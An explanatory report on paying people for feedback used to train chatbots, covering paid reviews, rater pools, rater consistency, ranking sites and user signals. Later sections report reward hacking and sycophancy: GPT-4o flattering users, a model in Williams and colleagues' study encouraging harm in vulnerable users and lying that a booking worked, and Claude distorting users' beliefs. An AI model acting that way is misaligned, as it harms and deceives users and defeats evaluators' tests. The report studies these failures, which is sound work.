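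Feedback can therefore become more representative without being worth its price. Suppose volunteers prefer the first answer about a landlord's deposit 73% of the time, and a broader group of paid users prefers it 69% of the time. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better would make the same choice with either group. In a reward model, the gap between the two answers' scores would shrink slightly, from 1.0 to 0.8. Whether that changes the chatbot's behaviour depends on how close the competing answers' scores are.

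The six-day difference also suggests that a developer gains little by paying for opinions users are about to give for free, and more by paying for opinions on subjects where users volunteer hardly any. Fradkin and Holtz point to an experiment by Pallais in an online labour market, where newcomers who were struggling to find work, and so had no reviews coming, did much better after someone hired and reviewed them.

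### When payment makes reviews warmer

Other experiments found that payment makes reviews more positive. In *Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing*, Woolley and Sharif (2021) found that paid reviews of videos, service providers and consumer brands contained more positive emotion relative to negative emotion than unpaid ones. The researchers measured this with two language-processing programs and human judges, according to Cornell Chronicle's *Incentivized Product Reviews Positive to a Fault*.

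Payment also made the writing more enjoyable, which is the opposite of crowding out, and that enjoyment may have made the reviews more positive. The effect was weaker when the reward wasn't tied to writing the review. These results concern the tone of what people wrote, which can become more positive while the star rating stays the same. They matter most for developers who collect written comments, since a model trained on those comments could learn from their tone as well as their content.

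*Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* reports that when one review platform suddenly began to pay, its reviews became more positive and lower in quality, compared with reviews on Amazon over the same period. New reviewers joined, but existing ones wrote less, which looks like crowding out. A disproportionate number of the reviews were about products that already had high ratings, so the increase in positivity may partly reflect what people chose to review. Chatbot users paid per reaction could similarly react mainly to answers that are easy to like.

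### When the seller pays

Reviewers may feel grateful to the person they are reviewing if that person rewards them. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested this by selling identical USB drives on eBay for about $4 each. Some listings promised buyers $1 or $2 back for "honest feedback". When the drives arrived promptly, all the feedback was positive, so the reward could not make it more positive.

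The researchers then started shipping the drives two weeks late. Without a reward, 12 of 20 buyers left feedback, and seven of the 12 were positive. With a $1 reward, nine of 12 were positive, and with $2, ten of 11. Cabral and Li conclude that sellers can buy feedback, but not unbiased feedback. They suspect that the reward led some annoyed buyers to leave no feedback rather than complain or lie. That is plausible, but the result depends on a handful of people. If three of the buyers offered $2 had complained instead of praising the seller, the positive share would have been 64%, close to the 58% without a reward.

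During the first phase, an assistant accidentally sent buyers their dollar before they had left any feedback. Buyers left 48 positive comments on 60 sales, the same as in the next phase, when they had to leave feedback before being paid. People who had already been paid had no financial reason to respond, so Cabral and Li suggest that buyers were returning a favour. This is weak evidence, because the dollar had little effect on response rates in the second phase either, and buyers who got their drive on time were always positive.

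Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, lets sellers offer similar rewards but decides who has earned them. An algorithm checks whether a comment is long enough and mentions the product's main features, regardless of whether it is favourable. Li, Tadelis and Zhou studied nearly seven million Taobao purchases in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2016). When a seller offered a reward on an item, buyers wrote more detailed comments, but the share of positive ratings fell very slightly.

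Sellers who offered rewards had better ratings overall. Li and colleagues attribute this to sellers of better products choosing to offer rewards, rather than to the rewards buying praise. A seller of shoddy jeans has little reason to pay for a detailed account of their faults, so a reward for honest detail suggests that the jeans are good. Buyers seem to have understood this, since an item's sales were nearly 30% higher with a reward than without one. However, sellers decided when to offer rewards, so other changes they made at the same time could explain part of the increase. Li had also proposed this kind of scheme to Alibaba, which owns Taobao and supplied the data.

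### What makes the difference

In *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Fradkin and Holtz note that a buyer may write a kinder review in return for a seller's reward. Airbnb guests had no such reason to favor their hosts, because the coupon came from Airbnb. The Mechanical Turk workers had no such reason to favor their employers either. This explains much of the difference between those studies and the eBay one, but the review platform that began paying reviewers also got warmer reviews, even though no seller had paid for them.

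What buyers must do to earn the money also matters. On eBay, any feedback earned the reward, so a grateful buyer could just click "positive." On Taobao, the buyer had to describe the product, and it is hard to write a flattering description of jeans that don't fit. Some Taobao sellers got around this by putting advertisements in their parcels that offered money only for positive feedback.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bars businesses from rewarding reviews on condition that they express a particular sentiment, even if the condition is only implied. Goodwin's *FTC Publishes New Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives two examples. A shop may write "Write a review and save 10% next time", but a steakhouse may not offer a $5 coupon to customers who say how much they loved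 their visit. Cabral and Li's request for honest feedback would probably be allowed, although it may still have produced biased feedback, since the rule can't stop a reward from making customers grateful.

A developer that pays users to rate its chatbot is closer to the eBay seller than to Airbnb, because it is paying for reviews of its own product. Users who get a month's free subscription for their feedback may feel mean clicking thumbs-down. Asking them to choose between two answers from the same chatbot should largely avoid this, since gratitude to the company gives them no reason to prefer either answer. Gratitude could still sway them towards the developer's answer if the other came from a competitor and they knew which was which.

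## Do paid raters choose what users would choose?

A developer can find out what users like by asking them to choose between two answers. If the developer hires raters to choose instead, their choices show what the raters like, or what they think the developer wants, and the developer has to hope that users would agree. Users might not, partly because raters come from different backgrounds and partly because raters are judging answers they don't need themselves.

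### Who the raters are

Early preference labels came from very few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and collect data, reports that about three-quarters of them were under 35 and 90% had a degree, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that only 19 raters replied when OpenAI asked what they thought of the job, and that most of those 19 enjoyed it and thought the pay was fair.

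When the pool of raters is small, a few busy people can supply much of the data. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that looked up its answers on the web, and the top five provided around half of the data. If one of those five preferred bullet points, that preference would have affected roughly a tenth of the dataset. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements still come from a very small pool of people, some of whom work for the developer.

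Other teams have paid for a broader sample. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people on Prolific £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They were born in 75 countries, and the team matched its British and American samples to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset. Its raters, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education. The table compares both datasets with one Anthropic released in 2022.

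| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

Even the broader samples leave people out. PRISM's raters all spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample as a whole still leaned white, Western and educated. Both teams also recruited people who had signed up for paid online work. A 60-year-old who does that may have more patience with computers than most people of 60, and a census quota for age won't correct for that difference.

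### How much groups disagree

PRISM's participants ranked the models differently depending on where they came from. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants also varied a lot. But no model came close to pleasing everyone. Americans preferred the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside answers from three other models chosen at random.

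Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the general population tended to get a worse model than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, the population did at least as well on average, but non-white participants did worse, which a developer looking only at average satisfaction would have missed.

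Raters' age may affect which models they prefer more than their ethnicity or politics does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. A pool of raters as young as InstructGPT's could therefore poorly represent what older users want. However, many lower-ranked models were so close that a tiny difference in taste could move one several places. The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to samples like this one.

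Even a representative group of raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the same five countries a set of everyday prompts, with answers chosen to reflect different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might or might not want comfort that draws on their faith. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

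A set of four answers from one model included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can only pick the best secular one, and hiring more religious raters won't change that. Prompting a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

Despite these differences, a mixed group of raters seems to share enough preferences to teach a model something that most of them will later like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on PRISM's ratings and invited 530 of the raters back two years later to compare it with others, without telling them which was which. Shown four answers to their own prompt, participants chose the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the same model without this training 22.0% of the time.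 A version tailored to each person's earlier ratings was chosen only slightly more often than the pooled one, at 31.8%. However, much of the pooled model's advantage came from longer answers, and the participants were again paid.

### The same person in a different position

Matching raters to users on age, country and religion does not put them in the same position. For example, a 28-year-old tenant in Manchester asks a chatbot about a deposit, while a rater who is also 28 and rents in Manchester sees two answers to the tenant's question.

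If a rater's written guidelines favour answers that admit uncertainty, the rater should choose the cautious answer, even if both the rater and the user would personally prefer a confident one. PRISM's raters had no guidelines about what makes a good answer, so their ratings probably reflect personal taste more closely than most commercial labels do.

The tenant also knows things that aren't in the prompt. Perhaps she has already written to the landlord twice, or the landlord is her uncle. An answer that recommends a firm letter may look excellent to the rater but be useless to her.

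The tenant will also live with the result, but this helps the developer only if she gives feedback after seeing how things turned out. If she clicks thumbs-up right after reading the answer, she knows no more than the rater about whether it will work. If she comes back three weeks later to complain that the deadline it gave was wrong, she tells the developer something few raters could.

Paid raters may be better than users at checking facts because they can take more time. OpenAI paid its WebGPT contractors by the hour, and they spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Few users would spend that long checking an answer before rating it. Users may still be better judges of whether an answer suits their situation.

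It isn't always clear what a user would choose, either. In PRISM-X, the model that participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for in 72% of cases. But their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they replied to first or wrote to most, only about 30 to 39% of the time. With four models to choose from, chance would give about 25%. A developer's raters could therefore agree with users' ratings but not with their behaviour, or the reverse.

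### Contractors who read users' conversations

Developers can remove one of these differences by giving raters real users' questions. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wanted, and rate and criticise several possible answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

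Rating real users' conversations brings the contractors' work closer to what people use the chatbot for. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which may include where the user lives. But they still have to guess what the user wanted, and the user isn't there to correct a wrong guess. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before contractors see a conversation, and it says its filter sometimes removes too much. In a question about a deposit, for example, the name of a city could be a personal detail that also determines which law applies.

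The verdict also still follows OpenAI's written guides. According to Cox, internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Users may enjoy flattery, so here OpenAI wants the contractors to choose differently from users. When raters and users disagree, the raters may therefore be making a mistake or doing what they were hired to do, and the developer needs to know which. It could ask some users to judge the same answers and examine the disagreements. If users object that the contractor misread their question, the labels are wrong, but if they wanted more praise, the developer has to decide whether to give it to them.

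The arrangement also reduces users' privacy. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. Users who learn that contractors read their chats may stop bringing up the subjects where good feedback is scarcest.

### Do raters have an opinion to report?

Guidelines, context and background matter only if the rater has a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect one. Labels range from non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion but were asked for one, to settled preferences, which stay the same over time and predict what people do. Constructed preferences fall in between. People put these together on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Some labels fall outside this range because the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the AI's answer.

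A label doesn't show which of these it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether raters are consistent. The developer can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or ask about several cases that involve the same value. Someone with a settled preference should pass all four tests, but so should someone who consistently misreads the instructions, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "comforting". The developer therefore also has to ask raters how they understand the criteria.

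PRISM accidentally contains some repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the Kanye West answer, which someone could see as balanced or as evasive.

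These examples don't show how common the problem is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The team also reports very different estimates of how many similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent, 19.9% in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix.

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%). These figures are rough because so few people took part, but if they are typical, the repeated pairs that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose would be a poor test of attention.

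Unstable choices can also look like disagreement between people. If a rater picks the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time, two of their choices on the same comparison will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will the choices of two such raters with the same tastes. The WebGPT contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. A developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the contractors had different values or the same values and unsteady judgement.

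### Does pay produce answers without opinions?

A user who has no opinion about "Hi there!" will probably ignore the thumbs buttons, but a paid rater has to move the slider to finish the task. Payment therefore seems likely to produce some answers from people who have no opinion, but Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary pay, so their results can't show how many. People also give such answers for reasons other than money. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, who asked people the same political questions at different times and found little connection between their answers on several issues. People also answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

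Forcing people to choose may harm feedback more than paying them does. Petrova and colleagues let participants declare a tie. Only 10% of verdicts on which model was better overall were ties, compared with 65% on trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations contain no evidence of which model is more ethical.

To see what a forced choice could do, suppose that 25% of raters think answer 1 is safer, 10% think answer 2 is, and 65% see no difference:

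| What the undecided raters do | Share choosing answer 1 | Score gap in favour of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie, which the developer leaves out | 71% | 0.92 |
| Pick at random | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Pick the longer answer, which is answer 2 | 25% | −1.10 |

Guessing only narrows the gap, but choosing by length reverses it.

A developer could pay raters the same for "no preference" as for a choice. Lazy raters would be tempted to click it every time, but the developer would catch them with golden questions, which have an obvious right answer. Honest "no preference" answers would also show the developer which pairs aren't worth labelling.

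### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Safety training has a serious problem if people without real opinions are deciding what counts as harmful.

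The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of two results from a simulation in an appendix, and that sum is not the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some verdicts would probably also change if a developer removed half the raters at random, but the simulation did not test this.

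Removing the less consistent half of the raters would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, not by over 13 as the paper also says. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the two halves, and the average for all raters lies about midway between them.

A bigger difficulty is what "inconsistent" means here. These raters didn't change their minds about a repeated prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

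inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of their scores picked at random

They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. For example, two raters might each score three prompts about drugs and three about fraud, with one innocent, one borderline and one dangerous prompt in each theme.

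| Rater | Drugs | Fraud | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Judges each request | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 | 1.25 |

The second rater reads more carefully but gets a worse consistency score. This matters because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from benign to dangerous. It might also help explain why the "inconsistent" raters were more lenient. Someone who sees that a question on a frightening topic is innocent will give it a low harm rating, which lowers their average and raises the variance within the theme.

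The evidence from rewording is more direct, since it compares pairs of prompts judged equivalent, which should get the same score. Within these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters as a group scored the first request 15 points higher, so some of them may have seen a real difference.

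Removing inconsistent raters could also remove real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. But it would exclude lenient opinions more often than strict ones. Li and colleagues found that some disagreement about harm reflects who the raters are. Raters who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated raters gave lower ones. These effects were small. Traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the team included interactions between traits.

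Asking raters the same questions twice would better separate disagreement from inconsistency. If raters match their own earlier choices 95% of the time but match one another only 68% of the time, they mostly disagree about what is good, and a developer who removes the outliers favors the majority's view. If both figures are 68%, the raters may not disagree at all, and collecting more labels would help more than dismissing raters.

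### Paid and unpaid votes on public rankings

Public rankings of AI models offer a rough comparison between paid raters and unpaid users. Voters on Arena, one such ranking, are unpaid and ask their own questions. Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena because its voters are anonymous and self-selected, and often vote after a very short exchange. Extremity bias is less of a worry than with reviews, since people visit the site to compare models. But programmers and AI enthusiasts probably make up a larger share of those visitors than of the public.

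Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to ratings from their paid participants in PRISM and to data from Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Arena's voters, and some open models, such as Zephyr, did significantly better. But the two datasets differed in more than pay. Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations about values and controversies, while Arena's voters brought more coding and practical tasks. They also told the models to keep their answers under about 50 words. PRISM's participants disliked refusals, which hurt a model's ranking more in conversations about subjects like abortion than in practical tasks like spreadsheets. Kirk and colleagues list the participants' incentives as one of several possible explanations.

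Yupp was closer to a site like Arena with payment added. Its users put their own questions to several models and earned credits for saying which answer they preferred. When Yupp launched in June 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that better feedback earned more credits, which people could spend on using the models or exchange for money. Users who came for the answers were much like Arena voters, but those who came for the money had a reason to invent questions and vote quickly. Yupp's ranking would have mixed votes from both groups. Paying more for better feedback would have discouraged quick clicking only if Yupp could tell careful votes from careless ones.

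Yupp had attracted 1.3 million users by the time it closed in March 2026, according to Failory, a newsletter about start-ups. Its founder said it had not found a strong enough fit with the market, according to TelecomLive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why*. Failory adds that AI companies increasingly wanted feedback from specialists, and that most people tire of comparing several answers when they need only one. A company can fail for these reasons whether or not its users vote carefully, so the closure is not evidence about the quality of paid votes.

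Organised voters can also deliberately distort the ranking on an open site that doesn't check who is voting. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection if voters can recognise a model by its style. A paid panel that verifies its members is harder to infiltrate, but payment also attracts people who open several accounts to earn more.

Developers can also distort rankings in ways that paying voters would not prevent. Petrova and colleagues cite research by Singh and others on developers who test models privately on ranking sites without disclosing it. A developer who enters ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result benefits from luck. If each version's score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average.

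A ranking site could isolate the effect of pay with an experiment on its own visitors. It could randomly advertise a reward to some people before they arrive and surprise some of the other visitors with the same reward. Comparing visitors who expected the money with those surprised by it would mostly show whom payment attracts, while comparing surprised visitors with unpaid ones would show whether payment changes how the same kind of person votes.

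## What does a model learn from unpaid user feedback?

People who vote on a ranking site go there to judge models. Most chatbot users just want an answer, and they reveal what they think of it in passing. A tenant who asks for a letter to her landlord might click thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase her request, say thanks, or rewrite half the letter before sending it.

### What each signal can reveal

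| What the tenant does | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | She liked or disliked the answer | Which part, and whether another answer would have been better |
| Chooses between two answers | Which one she prefers | Why, and whether either is correct |
| Asks again in different words | She didn't get what she wanted | Whether the answer or her question was at fault |
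| Says what is wrong | What she would change | Whether she is right |
| Says thanks | She is satisfied for now | Whether the letter will work |
| Edits the letter | Exactly which words she changed | Whether other tenants would change them too |
| Keeps chatting, or returns the next day | She finds the chatbot worth her time | Whether she is making progress or still stuck |

Follow-up messages are much more common than ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from Arena and WildChat. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. The paper counted complaints, rephrased questions and requests for more detail as feedback, along with praise, which was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, whereas only one in a thousand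 of Meta's chatbot messages got a heart.

Developers need software to find this feedback among millions of messages, and the software makes mistakes. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would also teach it to break its safety rules more often. Many of the Arena prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break those rules, and the users were thanking it for complying.

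A complaint may be sincere but apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to judge which complaints from real conversations would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question, and it kept 48%. The excluded complaints might help a chatbot serve the person who made them but would mislead it about other users.

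### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

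OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May blamed a combination of changes. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says the thumbs data probably amplified the problem.

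Changes that are harmless one at a time can together make a model favor flattery. Suppose the main reward scores an honest verdict on a bad business plan 1 point above a flattering one. If a thumbs signal adds 0.6 points for flattery, the honest verdict still scores 0.4 points higher. If another change adds 0.5 points for flattery instead, the honest verdict scores 0.5 points higher. With both changes, the flattering verdict scores 0.1 points higher, which a team that had tested each change separately would not have predicted.

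Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler diagnosis, reporting that teams inside OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights or describes how the update would have behaved without that data.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily.

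That trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with choices between answers and patterns of use. The model had been trained to earn thumbs-ups, so the trial partly measured what the training had rewarded. If users like flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it.

Unpaid users also exposed the problem within two days. Their written complaints described what was wrong, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can't do. They could also compare examples, and someone who would believe a single flattering answer may doubt it after seeing the model praise the idea of a soggy cereal cafe.

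OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when trial results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But the version it restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". So the changes in the April update can't have been the only cause of the problem.

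### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

Meta's experiment shows more clearly what a user signal does, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to hearts, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
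|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so it doesn't show that users found the answers less helpful. The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages to about 13.

People often use hearts to say goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart in the training data. The model apparently learned from this to end chats. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

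Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the scores from the reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised a justified refusal. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. That link to continued use gives a company a reason to want hearts, but it doesn't make them a measure of accuracy.

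### Learning which users will reward harm

A model could also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started from a small Llama model with safety training. It held conversations, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the team trained it to produce more of what got high ratings. They repeated this over several rounds in four settings:

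| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
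| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

These results are unsurprising, since all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. In the first setting, the team then made most users reward good advice and a small share reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to give most users appropriate advice while encouraging harmful behaviour in the few who rewarded it. It recognised these users from descriptions of their character, for instance as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

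Such behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 20 random conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing none of theirs. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

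The study shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers if something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such answers, because the team wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. The team also describes its setup for the advice setting as unrealistic.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier flagged conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over a personal decision. Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

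Users gave lower ratings when they had seen the consequences. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then said they regretted it. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But those in which users had apparently come to believe something false got more than average, presumably because these users didn't know they had been misled.

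This evidence is limited because people choose whether to click a thumb, as reviewers choose whether to write a review, and they rated whole conversations. Nobody knows how they would have rated a conversation in which Claude had been more careful. The team also tested a standard preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, on 360 invented prompts. It neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the harmful answers. That is a better result than the thumb ratings would suggest, though the two tests used different conversations.

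### Can user feedback make a model better?

User feedback can also contain information that a model lacks, such as whether its code crashed when someone ran it. Researchers disagree about how much this information helps in training.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. It saw the complaint for one set of rewrites and only the user's original question for the other. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. Using complaints from WildChat raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, where one of the models, Mistral-7B, scored 6.3 out of 10 with the complaints and 5.8 without. The complaints lowered scores on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, where the same model scored 31.8 with them and 51.7 without. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at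 following precise instructions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underrate feedback because the AI judges scoring the answers miss corrections. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly on coding and mathematics, and had a model plant four kinds of error in good answers. For example, it deleted the condition from a command so that the command erased every account instead of only inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then revised the answers, with and without simulated feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

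| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| "This is wrong" | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

A thumbs-down is like the feedback in the second row, and a detailed complaint is like the feedback in the third or fourth. Telling the smaller model only that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of telling it how to fix the problem.

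The team also tried 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model addressed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% when not, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. These figures are less reliable because a model given a complaint is bound to address it more often, even if the complaint is mistaken. A person who checked a sample of the automated verdicts also agreed with them only a little more than chance (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

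The researchers then selected cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which answer was better. For the larger model's answers, the stronger model chose the corrected one 55% of the time when the error was planted and 34% when the complaint was real. It could also declare a tie, so some of the other cases were ties rather than wrong choices. The results for planted errors still show that an AI judge can miss an important correction, which may explain part of Liu, Zhang and Choi's disappointing results. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise answers, so they haven't shown that training on the same feedback would work.

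Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train on real follow-up messages, without first sorting them into praise and complaints. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model that complaint and calculate how likely it would then have been to write each word of its original answer. Training adjusts each word according to

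adjustment = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 60% to 15%, the adjustment is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and the model becomes less likely to write that word next time. A message unrelated to the answer should hardly change the probabilities, so it should have little effect.

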